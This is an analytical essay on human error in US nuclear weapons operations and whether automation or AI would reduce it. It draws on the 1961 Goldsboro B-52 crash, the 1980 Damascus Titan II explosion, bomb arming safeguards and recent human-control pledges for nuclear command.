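# Human error in nuclear weapons operations and the case for automation

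## What human error means and the argument for automation

Human error in nuclear weapons operations is any action or omission that departs from what the person intended or what the job required. The person may store, repair, move, guard, operate or command the weapons. The term does not assign blame, so a technician who misreads a smudged manual has made an error even if whoever printed the manual is mostly at fault.

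The United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945 and has recorded many human errors in operating them, from a technician dropping a tool in a missile silo to someone loading a training tape into a live warning computer. One common answer is automation, which means having a machine do a task that a person did before. Nuclear forces have used automation for decades, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have revived the case for much more of it. The argument is that people make errors in nuclear operations and machines do not tire or panic, so handing tasks to machines would make the operations safer.

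### The premises

Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, puts the claim modestly. Machine learning, he writes, "could mitigate human error or bias in nuclear decision-making" if states built it into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, command posts and procedures through which a state detects an attack and directs its nuclear forces. The "could" matters. To get from "people make errors" to "automation would reduce them", an advocate needs three premises:

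1. People fail at the task at a known rate.
2. A machine fails less often at the same task, under the same conditions.
3. The machine brings no new failure worse than the ones it removes.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. A machine might do better than people on an ordinary day and still fail, once in ten years, in a way that no person would. Or it might be excellent, but nobody could show that it was an improvement because nobody had counted how often people made mistakes.

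In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls humans "highly fallible" and expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security work. He denies that AI is therefore always the right answer. That seems correct on logic alone. Human fallibility shows that a failure rate exists but not how large it is, so it establishes only part of the first premise and neither of the other two.

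Nuclear organisations must always be able to launch on a valid order and must never allow an accidental or unauthorised launch. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this the "always-never dilemma" and thought it effectively impossible to meet both demands in full. A device that makes an unauthorised launch harder may also block an authorised one, so a claim that a machine has a lower failure rate means little unless it specifies which of the two failures has become rarer.

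### What advocates expect, and what worries them

Few writers on this subject are simply for or against automation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, start from the safety gains that automation has brought to nuclear power plants and commercial airliners. They expect that many uses of automation in nuclear operations, if done properly, would raise reliability, lower the risk of accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. Rautenbach hopes software will sort intelligence far faster than an analyst can, without anger, fear or adrenaline. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds a use relevant to the old false alarms. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or detect when a sensor's readings resemble those of a faulty sensor.

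The doubts come largely from the same writers. Rautenbach's main one is brittleness, the tendency of a capable system to fail badly when its input differs slightly from its training data. He describes a system trained to win Atari video games consistently that played badly when one or two random pixels appeared on the screen. His examples date from 2019 or before, and AI systems have improved enormously since then. But there is still reason to expect trouble in nuclear warning, because nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack. Developers must train and test on simulations, and a system can do very well on a simulation that is wrong.

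Rautenbach also points out that a machine can learn human error instead of removing it. Amazon trained a tool for screening job applicants on the résumés of people who had succeeded before, most of them men, and shut it down after finding that it favoured men. A warning system trained on analysts' past judgements of a rival state could pick up the analysts' suspicions in the same way, and its users would then mistake that prejudice for a neutral calculation.

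People who supervise machines can trust them too much or too little. Horowitz and his co-authors treat automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, as one of the main risks. They also describe the opposite problem, which they call a trust gap. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people kept choosing human forecasters after watching an algorithm outperform them, and they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after each had made a mistake. A military could therefore reject a machine that was safer. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, want designers to give machines the work that needs speed and precision, and people the work that needs context and judgment. They object to the usual arrangement, in which a person watches a machine for hours as a backup and must spot the one moment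 when it goes wrong, because people are bad at that job.

The organisations that produced the nuclear safety record would also buy, test, maintain and supervise any machines that replaced people. This is awkward for advocates of automation, because a worse record seems to strengthen their case but also gives more reason to doubt that these organisations would manage the machines well. An air force that loses track of its warheads, for example, may also lose track of its software versions. Horowitz and colleagues make the general point briefly, and it deserves more weight than they give it.

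Some arguments for automation have nothing to do with error. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the leadership was lost, launch authority would pass to a relatively junior officer in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, test a different motive, making threats more believable. They presented British members of parliament and samples of the British public with a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia in which the Russian threats varied. They found some evidence, which they call somewhat inconsistent, that people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out. The members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought that automated threats were more likely to end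 in accidental nuclear use. A government that wanted its threats to be more believable might automate even if it expected more accidents.

There is some dispute over how far anyone wants to take automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin holds that no serious proposal has emerged to let a computer make the launch decision. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2019 article in which Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin urged the United States to develop its own Dead Hand. That proposal contradicts Lin only if one considers it serious and if the officer in the bunker would have little real say in the decision.

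### Where the errors happen

The argument about AI mostly concerns one part of a large organisation. US nuclear forces do at least six kinds of work, and the best-documented failures are spread unevenly across them.

| Part of the work | What people do there | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Keep, count and guard the weapons | Minot, 2007 |
| Maintenance | Inspect and repair weapons, missiles and aircraft | Damascus, 1980 |
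| Transport | Move weapons between bunkers, aircraft and bases | Minot, 2007 |
| Alert crews | Stand ready in launch centres, bombers and submarines | Goldsboro, 1961; Malmstrom, 2014 |
| Warning | Watch satellites and radars, and judge whether an alarm is real | False warnings, 1979 to 1983 |
| Launch decision | Decide on nuclear use, then verify and pass on the order | None of these |

None of the four best-known cases of human failure, or alleged failure, in nuclear weapons operations involved a decision to launch. A bomber on alert broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard. A routine repair at Damascus, Arkansas, ended with a missile exploding in its silo. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded nuclear warheads onto a bomber without knowing it, and missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana cheated on their proficiency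 tests.

Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, observes that when most people hear of AI and nuclear weapons together, they think first of leaders handing the decision for nuclear war to a machine. Decision-making is only one of the five functions that, according to Shanahan, official US doctrine assigns to nuclear command and control. The others are force management, planning, situation monitoring and force direction. Force management includes training, maintenance and logistics, so the Damascus repair and the Malmstrom tests fall within nuclear command and control as the military defines it.

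The argument from human error is weakened because most of the evidence comes from work that the AI debate seldom covers. Storage, maintenance and transport have a record, with many repetitions of similar tasks. The launch decision has almost none, since no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, and nobody can calculate a human failure rate from that.

Lin's criteria for sorting possible uses of AI partly fit this picture. He considers a use less risky when mistakes do little harm, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, someone can check it against a clear correct answer, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and other safeguards can limit the damage if it fails. The more of these conditions hold, the better the case for using AI. By these criteria, predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will break so that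 crews can replace it first, is a good candidate, while judging in a few minutes whether an adversary intends to attack is a poor one.

Lin says that errors in predictive maintenance might cause only minor inconvenience. That is fair for software that schedules replacement parts, but it doesn't describe nuclear maintenance in general well, because the accident at Damascus began during routine maintenance and killed a man.

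### Where AI stands in nuclear forces now

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, but he thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems, such as intelligence and surveillance. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the paper, says many of these uses are already visible in conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

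The Pentagon's AI priorities lie mostly outside nuclear operations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their article from two years earlier and find nuclear AI "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues on using AI to defend NC3 against cyberattack. AI is also moving closer to nuclear operations through warning systems. Agahi reports that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to cut false missile tracks for the US Space Force, and that a Pentagon technology office has announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were now integral to its mission of interpreting large streams of data.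 These accounts describe AI spreading in areas around NC3, with little public detail about its use within NC3 itself.

Governments have promised to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects these commitments. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. US legislation that year made it policy that AI must not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies that keep nuclear command, control and communications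 under human control, and in May 2026 Russia declared that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear affairs. The United States repeated its pledge to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases in its report for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, thinks the principle is necessary but far too weak. Lin explains why with an example in which software handles every step from the satellite to a confident recommendation to the president, who then decides. A human is in the loop but knows only what the software has reported. The wording of a report can itself mislead, as Depp and Scharre illustrate with an imagined algorithm that detects the fuelling of a missile. An analyst who sees "fueling" on the screen may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" already includes a conclusion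 about what the fuelling means.

Proposals for closing this gap are still fairly general. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues for agreements between states that would turn the political principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are periodic, independent checks on the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use, and to revise them for AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems work largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but Williams doubts that either assumption still holds. Most of the pledges concern the decision to use a weapon, so a government could honour them fully while automating a storage bunker or a repair schedule however it liked.

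### Kinds of error

"Human error" covers several kinds of failure, and a machine that prevents one kind may not prevent another. A driver refuelling a rented diesel car can illustrate them all.

A *slip* is doing the wrong thing by accident, as when the driver of a diesel car reaches for the diesel nozzle and picks up the petrol one. A *mistake* is doing the wrong thing through misjudgment. For example, the driver believes the car runs on petrol and fills it with petrol as planned. A *violation* is knowingly breaking a rule. If the rental company tells customers to check the label inside the fuel flap, a driver with a queue behind might skip the check. A *latent condition* is a weakness in design, procedure, training or management that goes unnoticed until an error exposes it, such as a fuel label that peeled off months earlier and that nobody replaced. *Recovery* is detecting and correcting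 a failure before it does its full harm, as when the driver sees the wrong fuel on the receipt before starting the engine and a mechanic drains the tank.

Comparisons between people and machines can easily leave out recovery, the catching of errors after they are made, and including it can reverse the result. In an invented example, people load the wrong item once in 1,000 attempts and their colleagues catch 99 of every 100 such errors, so one wrong item in 100,000 gets through. A machine errs only once in 10,000 attempts, but people trust it, check it less carefully, and catch only half of its errors. One wrong item in 20,000 then gets through, five times as many as without the machine. The machine would be safer only if people caught more than 90 percent of its errors.

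### Kinds of automation

"Automation" is just as imprecise a term. The simplest kind is a fixed mechanical safeguard. Some diesel cars have a spring-loaded flap in the filler neck that opens only for the wider diesel nozzle. The flap stops both the slip and the mistake, whatever the driver believes. Anyone can inspect it, but it can wear out or jam. Nuclear weapons contain similar devices, such as switches that close only after certain physical events.

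Conventional software follows if-then rules that programmers have written. Airliner autopilots, much of the automation in nuclear power plants, and most of the computers in the nuclear enterprise work this way. Horowitz and his co-authors judge such systems reliable in predictable settings but often poor in new ones, because they can only follow the rules they have. Lin notes that when one fails, an engineer can, at least in principle, trace the path from input to output.

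Machine learning replaces the written rules with patterns that a computer extracts from data. These patterns are stored as a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot read as rules. Machine learning can recognise a missile in a cluttered image, a task for which nobody knows how to write the rules. It is also the hardest kind of automation to check before use or explain after a failure.

The distinction reveals a weakness in the case for AI. Horowitz and his co-authors say that by "automated" they generally mean older, rule-based systems, and the good record of automation in airliners and power plants was largely achieved with those. In 2019 they thought machine learning was too immature to run high-risk nuclear tasks without human control. It has improved greatly since and may now deserve more trust, but that trust must be based on its own record, because an autopilot's decades of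 safe flying are little evidence that a neural network can read radar returns reliably.

### Four questions for each case

Testing the argument against real events means asking the same things of each one:

1. What failed?
2. What stopped the failure, or limited it?
3. What would automation have changed?
4. What new failure could the automation have brought?

The answer to the first question may be a person, a part, a procedure or several of these. An official finding of "human error" does not fully answer it, because a latent condition may lie behind the error. The answer to the second may be a safety device, an alert sergeant or luck, though luck should not be credited to the people or the machinery. For the third, "automation" has to mean a particular device doing a particular job, since an imaginary machine that never errs would have prevented everything. Enthusiasts tend to skip the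 fourth question. Even the flap in the filler neck has a drawback, because a driver who runs out of fuel on a country road may find that the spout of an emergency fuel can is too narrow to open it.

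## The Goldsboro bomber crash of 1961

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a US Air Force B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out of it. Neither caused a nuclear explosion, though one came close enough to trouble weapons engineers for decades. A wing failure started the accident, not an operator's error, although Goldsboro is a standard example in arguments about human error and nuclear weapons.

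### What brought the bomber down

The aircraft was on airborne alert. Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack on their bases could not destroy them all. Bombs on such flights had to be ready for use at short notice. In older designs, crews had kept the fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible) separate from the rest of the bomb until they needed it. The two Mark 39 bombs on this flight were "sealed-pit" weapons, with the fissile material built in, so safety now depended on pins, switches and rules. Officials had great confidence in these safeguards. In a declassified 1958 paper included in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible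 factor". An officer who briefed President Eisenhower that year said the probability "approaches zero".

H. D. Bickelman, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety engineering of US nuclear weapons, flew to the site that day and wrote up what he learned in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961). During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker crew saw fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing and stopped refuelling. The pilot reported the leak to his base, which told him to stay over the ocean and burn off fuel. The leak then became a major rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel, about 17 tonnes, in two minutes. The base told him to land. He still had full control and was making a practice approach at about 10,000 feet, the normal check before landing a damaged aircraft, when he lost control and all or part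 of a wing apparently came off. He ordered the crew of eight to bail out, and five survived.

Later accounts agree that the right wing broke but disagree on how. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, repeats the official finding of structural failure. According to Wrightsville Beach Magazine, the wing sheared off when the pilot lowered the landing flaps, which on this model could only be fully up or fully down. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* attributes the break to a fire and explosion after the crew had left, which is hard to reconcile with the crew having bailed out because the aircraft was already out of control.

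If lowering the flaps did make the weakened wing fail, the pilot triggered the break-up, but he was preparing to land a crippled aircraft, as instructed. An autopilot flying the same approach would presumably have lowered them too. Someone may have made an error much earlier, in designing, building or inspecting the wing, but Bickelman gives no cause for the leak, so any such error remains unidentified.

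### How a Mark 39 was meant to arm

In a deliberate attack, the crew would have taken the first three steps and the bomb's own machinery the rest:

1. The pilot turns on a readiness switch in the cockpit, the T-380, which enables a separate control box at the navigator's station, the T-249.
2. The navigator uses the T-249 to send a 28-volt signal to the arm/safe switch inside the bomb, the MC-772, which turns from "safe" to "arm".
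3. The crew pull a lanyard, a cord running back to the bomb bay, which removes the safing pins that hold the bomb's arming rods in place.
4. As the bomb drops, the rods pull out and trigger a generator. Its single electrical pulse starts a low-voltage battery and a timer, and the parachute opens.
5. Once the bomb has fallen far enough, a pressure switch closes. Current can now pass through the arm/safe switch, provided it is at "arm", and operate a second safety switch that connects the firing unit to a high-voltage battery.
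6. After 42 seconds the timer starts the high-voltage battery, which charges the firing unit.
7. When the bomb hits the ground, a crush switch in its nose closes and the firing unit sets off the explosives around the fissile core.

According to the National Security Archive's (2022) introduction to Stevens's history, safety experts had added the T-380 because they thought it "too easy to arm a bomb" with the T-249 alone. The new switch required a second crew member to confirm the intention to release.

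The MC-772, a switch inside the bomb, stopped the detonation sequence at Goldsboro. Both of the Archive's accounts mistakenly credit the T-249, which was in the aircraft, as was the T-380. Investigators found only fragments of the T-249 equipment and could not tell how it had been set. The survivors said that all the switches had been in the safe position when they left, and Bickelman thought the state of the bombs supported their account. The distinction matters because even if a crew leaves every cockpit control at "safe", the switch in the bomb can still turn if 28 volts reach it by another route.

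### What happened in the two bombs

The lanyard was fastened in the pilots' compartment. As the aircraft broke up, the compartment separated from the bomb bay, and the lanyard pulled out the safing pins just as a crew member would have. The bombs then fell, and their arming rods pulled out.

| Part | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Started | Started |
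| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran its full course | Stopped on impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Started | Did not start |
| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Pointed to "arm", but the contacts had apparently never closed |

Bomb 1 left the aircraft at about 9,000 feet and came down by parachute. It landed upright with its nose buried 18 inches in the sandy soil. Its battery had started and its timer had finished, but no current had passed the arm/safe switch, so the firing unit had no charge.

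Bomb 2 came loose later, perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 feet above the ground, and buried itself in a field. It made a crater nine feet across, and the first people on the scene thought that its conventional explosives had gone off. Bickelman's team ruled that out after finding the parts together in the hole. But R. N. Brodie still wrote in a 1987 Sandia review, excerpted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), that the explosives had detonated.

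The switch in bomb 2 has caused more alarm than it should. The National Security Archive describes the bomb as virtually armed because the impact turned the switch's indicator to "arm". But the impact also tore the switch's rotating parts away from its contacts, and nothing could have charged the firing unit anyway because the high-voltage battery was still dormant. It is still unsettling that a hard knock could move the indicator on the same type of switch that was protecting bomb 1. Part of bomb 2, containing uranium, is still in the ground. Excavators dug down 50 feet without finding it, and the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there.

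### How near bomb 1 came

In February 1961 Bickelman wrote that the safety features had "behaved in a normal manner" and that the bomb had done what a bomb released in the safe condition should do. Eight years later Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, looked at the same facts and concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. According to Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, Jones counted four safeguards on the bomb, of which two did not work in the air and a third failed during the fall.

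The two men agreed about what had happened. Bickelman also named the arm/safe switch as the device that had prevented full operation. Jones was right to count only one barrier. Investigators also found Bomb 1's second safety switch, the one in step 5, at "safe", but that switch could operate only on current that had already passed through the arm/safe switch. If the arm/safe switch had turned early enough in the fall, the second switch would have operated too.

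Jones thought it "credible" that a mid-air break-up could short a live wire to the arming line. This would have turned the switch, removing that barrier, and could have produced a nuclear explosion. Other evidence supports him. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribes, an engineer mentions some 30 incidents in which switches of this kind had operated inadvertently. Brodie explained in his 1987 review that the switch was vulnerable because any 28-volt direct current could run its motor, and the wire leading to it might be tens of feet long.

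A case from 1962 shows how this could happen without a crash. Ground crews at an overseas base unloaded four Mark 28 bombs from an aircraft that had been standing alert and found the ready/safe switches, the equivalent safety switches on those bombs, in the armed position. According to Stevens, an investigator took seven months to find the cause. A loose nut in a junction box had connected an obsolete radar-heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the T-249. Because one nut had armed all four bombs, counting their switches as separate protections would have been a serious error.

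None of this yields a probability, because the thirty-odd failures are known but nobody has published how many switches were in service or for how long. The nearest thing to an estimate is in an Air Force memo from January 1958, quoted by the researcher Hans Kristensen. It put the chance of a nuclear detonation at one in 500 for a sealed-pit weapon released or jettisoned with its safing pins removed. The estimate was presumably meant for cases where the crew had removed the pins, but at Goldsboro the lanyard pulled them out. One in 500 was only an informed guess, but it is a long way from "approaches zero", and it came from the same Air Force in the same year as Eisenhower's briefing.

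Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told a meeting in 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion in crashes in North Carolina and Texas. That is a fair description of bomb 1, which came close to exploding in the sense that it needed only one more fault, of a type that occurred dozens of times on other occasions. The crew deserve credit for leaving the controls at "safe", and the switch's designers for making one that stayed there, but it was luck that no short circuit occurred.

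### A sequence that ran without a person

Removing the safing pins was supposed to show that someone had deliberately decided to drop the bomb. At Goldsboro, a cord pulled the pins out as the aircraft broke apart. The generator, battery and timer then worked as designed, though their designers had not intended them to operate in an accident.

The later arming steps had to be automatic because nobody can ride down with a bomb to arm it at the right moment. The designers chose physical signs of a real attack as triggers: rods pulling free, a change in air pressure, the passing of 42 seconds and a hard landing. All of these also occur when a bomb falls out of a broken aircraft. Horowitz and his co-authors judge rule-based automation to be reliable in predictable settings and poor in new ones. This fits the Mark 39 well, even though its "rules" were springs and contacts.

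More automation in the aircraft probably would not have helped. A better fuel sensor might have found the leak before the tanker crew did, but it could not have repaired the wing. An uncrewed bomber would have spared three lives but still dropped the bombs. A computer with authority to arm the bombs would have increased the danger by adding another source of the 28-volt signal that had to be kept from the switch.

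People do look at fault for the delay in installing a safety modification. Sandia had already designed the modification, Alt 197, for the Mark 39. Its new arm/safe switch also held back the low-voltage battery while at "safe", and the modification made the safing pins and their lanyard unnecessary. It was approved in January 1960, but neither Goldsboro bomb had it a year later. Stevens writes that the kits were in the supply pipeline, and that after the crash this type of bomb came off deployment and went into storage until the work was complete. He knew of no procedure then, and perhaps none when he was writing decades later, for checking that safety modifications reach the weapons on time.

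The delay was a latent condition, but whether it also counts as human error depends on what the schedule required. Ordinary automation might have helped here. Software that lists every bomb still waiting for a safety modification is far removed from the launch chain, and it meets most of Lin's conditions for a low-risk use: people have time to check the list, the right answer is clear, and a mistake does little immediate harm.

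### The engineers' reply

Sandia's engineers were worried about sealed-pit weapons before Goldsboro. In February 1959 the laboratory produced a study, apparently drafted by Carl Carlson, a young physicist who had collected accident data from reluctant armed services. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Carlson rated the risk of a spontaneous nuclear detonation at one in a hundred million. That figure excluded human error, though he did not consider it negligible. Much of his study is about protecting weapons from people, including careless, malicious and "psychotic" ones.

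His remedies mostly kept people away from the critical parts. He favoured a "wooden" bomb, sealed and tamper-proof, that would need as little handling as a block of wood. He also discussed locking up the T-249, or adding a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm. He nevertheless concluded that weapons kept at high readiness could never be perfectly safe and that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". That same month, Thomas Power, the general in charge of Strategic Air Command, likewise called for a balance between safety and quick reaction. Among other things, he disliked the lanyard and wanted to replace it for operational reasons.

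Engineers who design safeguards against human error also have to persuade the people whose errors they are guarding against. Sandia called its environmental sensing devices, which complete a missile warhead's arming circuits only during flight, "goofproofers" when it showed them to the military. Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive, which cites Stevens.

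In the late 1960s a policy review decided that, for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, the annual risk of an accidental nuclear detonation should be no greater than one in a million, in normal handling and in accidents alike. Spread evenly over ten thousand weapons, that is one in ten billion per weapon per year. Experience can't confirm a risk that small. If the annual risk for the whole arsenal had been one in a hundred since 1957, when the sealed-pit Mark 39 entered the stockpile, it would have been ten thousand times the limit, yet the chance of reaching 2026 without an accidental detonation would still have been about one in two.

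The case for safety therefore has to come from the design. Sandia responded with two ideas, called strong links and weak links. Stevens dates these enhanced safety designs to 1968 to 1972, and Sandia set up an organisation for weapon design safety in 1968.

A *strong link* is a switch that blocks the arming signal, even through fire, shock and stray voltage. Modern US designs use two. One closes only when it receives a specific code from the operators, and the other only under the physical conditions of a real flight to a target. A frayed wire can supply 28 volts, as the loose nut did in 1962, but it is very unlikely to produce the right code.

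A *weak link* is a part that the bomb needs to detonate, such as a capacitor. Designers choose one that heat or crushing will permanently disable. In a fire, the weak link should fail before the strong links stop blocking signals, so that any signal that gets through cannot detonate the bomb.

Designers expected a single strong link to fail roughly one time in a thousand, and they wanted the arming system, which has two, to fail less than one time in a million. If the two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But if the same event disables the second link in one out of every hundred cases where the first fails, the chance rises to 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is ten times too high. The two links therefore respond to different things.

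Even so, the protection depends on the type of accident. Bomb 1 fell a long way and opened its parachute, much as it would have in a real attack. A link that senses flight might therefore have closed, just as the pressure switch did, leaving only the coded link to prevent a detonation.

Old weapons stayed in service long after the new ideas appeared. In the mid-1970s Sandia found that it could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was under some accident conditions, and it identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. Senior officials reasoned that further study and gradual replacement would be enough because no accidental detonation had yet occurred. That record was weak evidence of safety, just as the years since 1957 cannot confirm the one-in-a-million standard.

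### Passive safeguards and automated judgment

A weak link is a machine that prevents disasters, so an advocate of automation could reasonably cite it as evidence. But it is limited evidence for an AI system that interprets radar data, because the two differ in important ways.

A weak link, such as a capacitor that fails at a certain temperature, will fail whether the fire began with a crash, an attack or a cigarette. Engineers can burn and crush samples until they know how the part behaves, as Sandia did with older weapon components. By contrast, a system that judges whether an attack is under way has to distinguish a real attack from everything that resembles one, including cases that nobody has thought to test.

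The two also differ in how they fail. A weak link that breaks too easily produces a dud, which is a real drawback for a military that wants its weapons always to work, but kills nobody by accident. A warning system can miss an attack or report one that isn't there, and adjusting it to make one error rarer usually makes the other more common. The Mark 39's arming sequence falls between the two. It was entirely mechanical, but it relied on indirect signs that someone had dropped the bomb on purpose, and at Goldsboro those signs were misleading.

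Passive safeguards also depend on human decisions. The first weapon with the new safety hardware was a version of the B61 bomb, which stood alert in Europe on ageing F-4 fighters. The F-4 had no equipment to send the coded signal in flight, so Stevens wanted loading crews to enter it on the ground, as late as practical. Instead, the Air Force chose to have the strong link that needed the signal bypassed during loading, so the aircraft stood alert with one of the two safety features disabled. This was a deliberate decision to put readiness ahead of safety, rather than an operator's error.

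The most effective change after Goldsboro was to stop flying bombers on airborne alert with nuclear weapons aboard, which required no new device but took seven years. Another nuclear-armed B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, in January 1966, and one more crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The Pentagon ended the flights only after these accidents, as Michael Krepon notes in Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013).

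## The Damascus Titan II explosion of 1980

The Air Force could stop flying armed bombers on alert in 1968 partly because missiles in silos had taken over some of their work, as Reese notes in *DoD nuclear mishaps*. The largest was the Titan II, which was 103 feet tall and carried a nine-megaton warhead. One Titan II exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, at about 3 a.m. on 19 September 1980, eight and a half hours after a maintenance worker dropped part of a wrench. The explosion killed one airman, injured 21 other people and threw the warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

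The Damascus explosion began with a human error, unlike the Goldsboro accident, which began with a broken wing. This makes Damascus one of the better examples for advocates of automating nuclear maintenance.

### A missile that was always fuelled

The Titan II's predecessors needed 15 to 20 minutes of preparation, including fuelling, before launch. According to the National Park Service's *Titan II ICBM Launch Complex Sites* (2000), the Titan II could launch in under a minute because its propellants stayed on board. Each of its two stages had a tank of Aerozine 50 fuel and a tank of oxidizer, which supplies the oxygen the fuel needs to burn. The two liquids ignite when they touch. Both are poisonous, so the people who handled them wore sealed suits with their own air supply.

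A crew of four ran each site from an underground control centre in 24-hour shifts. They called in a specialist Propellant Transfer System team from the base for work on the propellants. The missile was kept fully fuelled to allow a quick launch, so the team did routine repairs with the propellants on board.

### From the socket to the explosion

On 18 September the crew found that the pressure in an oxidizer tank was slightly low, as one of them recalls in the PBS Wisconsin documentary *Command and Control*. The base sent a team to restore the pressure. David Powell was 21 and considered a highly experienced technician, according to the broadcaster WHRO, while Jeffrey Plumb had just turned 19 and was still in training.

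In *Titan II Missile Complex 374-7*, an article for a military safety magazine, Knight writes that the two men had already gone down several flights of stairs when they realised their torque wrench was still in the truck. A torque wrench lets its user control how tightly a part is fastened, and the Air Force had recently made it compulsory for this job. One of the men picked up a ratchet instead, knowing it would do the job. At about 6:30 p.m. the socket, the heavy metal cup that fits over the part, came off the ratchet and fell down the silo. It bounced off the missile's mount and punched a hole in the first-stage fuel tank.

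Accounts differ on the tool's weight and how far it fell. Time's *Light on the Road to Damascus*, written days after the accident, gives three pounds and 70 feet. Knight and the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* put the fall at about 80 feet. The National Park Service's *Titan II ICBM Launch Complex 374-7 Site* (2000) gives 8.75 pounds and about 66 feet. These figures are probably the best available because it draws on the missile wing's own histories and summarises the Air Force investigations, although it misdates the accident by two days. In the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Explosive era*, former Titan II commander Ken Grunewald says the substitute wrench had been used as a doorstop, but he was in Nebraska that night and must have learned this from someone else.

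Fuel vapour from the leak was filling the silo and could ignite. The missile might also collapse, because the draining fuel tank was near the bottom and supported a full oxidizer tank and the warhead. If the fuel tank buckled, the fuel and oxidizer would mix.

Alarms sounded in the control room, but the crew had no checklist for a punctured tank. The wing commander formed a team to assess the hazard, and by 9 p.m. the site's staff had left. About an hour later security police began moving residents out. Officials urged the 1,400 people within five miles to flee without stopping to close their doors. Meanwhile the Air Force was calling experts across the country. Grunewald, who was in the command centre of Strategic Air Command, said "it was not a pretty sight." The command also ran the missile force, but its specialists had no checklist either.

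Eventually commanders decided to send people back in. Rex Hukle and Greg Devlin cut through the security fence and broke open an electrically locked steel door with a crowbar and other hand tools. Devlin later recalled that they tried to pump open a 6,000-pound blast door but ran low on air. David Livingston and Jeff Kennedy then went in to measure the fuel vapour and got the maximum reading.

Accounts of the last few minutes before the explosion differ. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, Livingston and Kennedy had just returned to the surface and sat down to wait for instructions when the missile exploded. Knight writes that at 3 a.m. they were ordered to re-enter the silo and turn on an exhaust fan, and that the missile exploded shortly after they went in. Both accounts could be partly right if the men started the fan and then climbed out. Neither says who gave the order or what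 ignited the vapour. The Defense Department summary reproduced in The Broken Arrow Project's *September 19, 1980* says only that fuel vapours in the silo ignited and exploded. The fan is an obvious candidate because an electric motor can spark when it starts, but a missile silo contains plenty of other electrical equipment.

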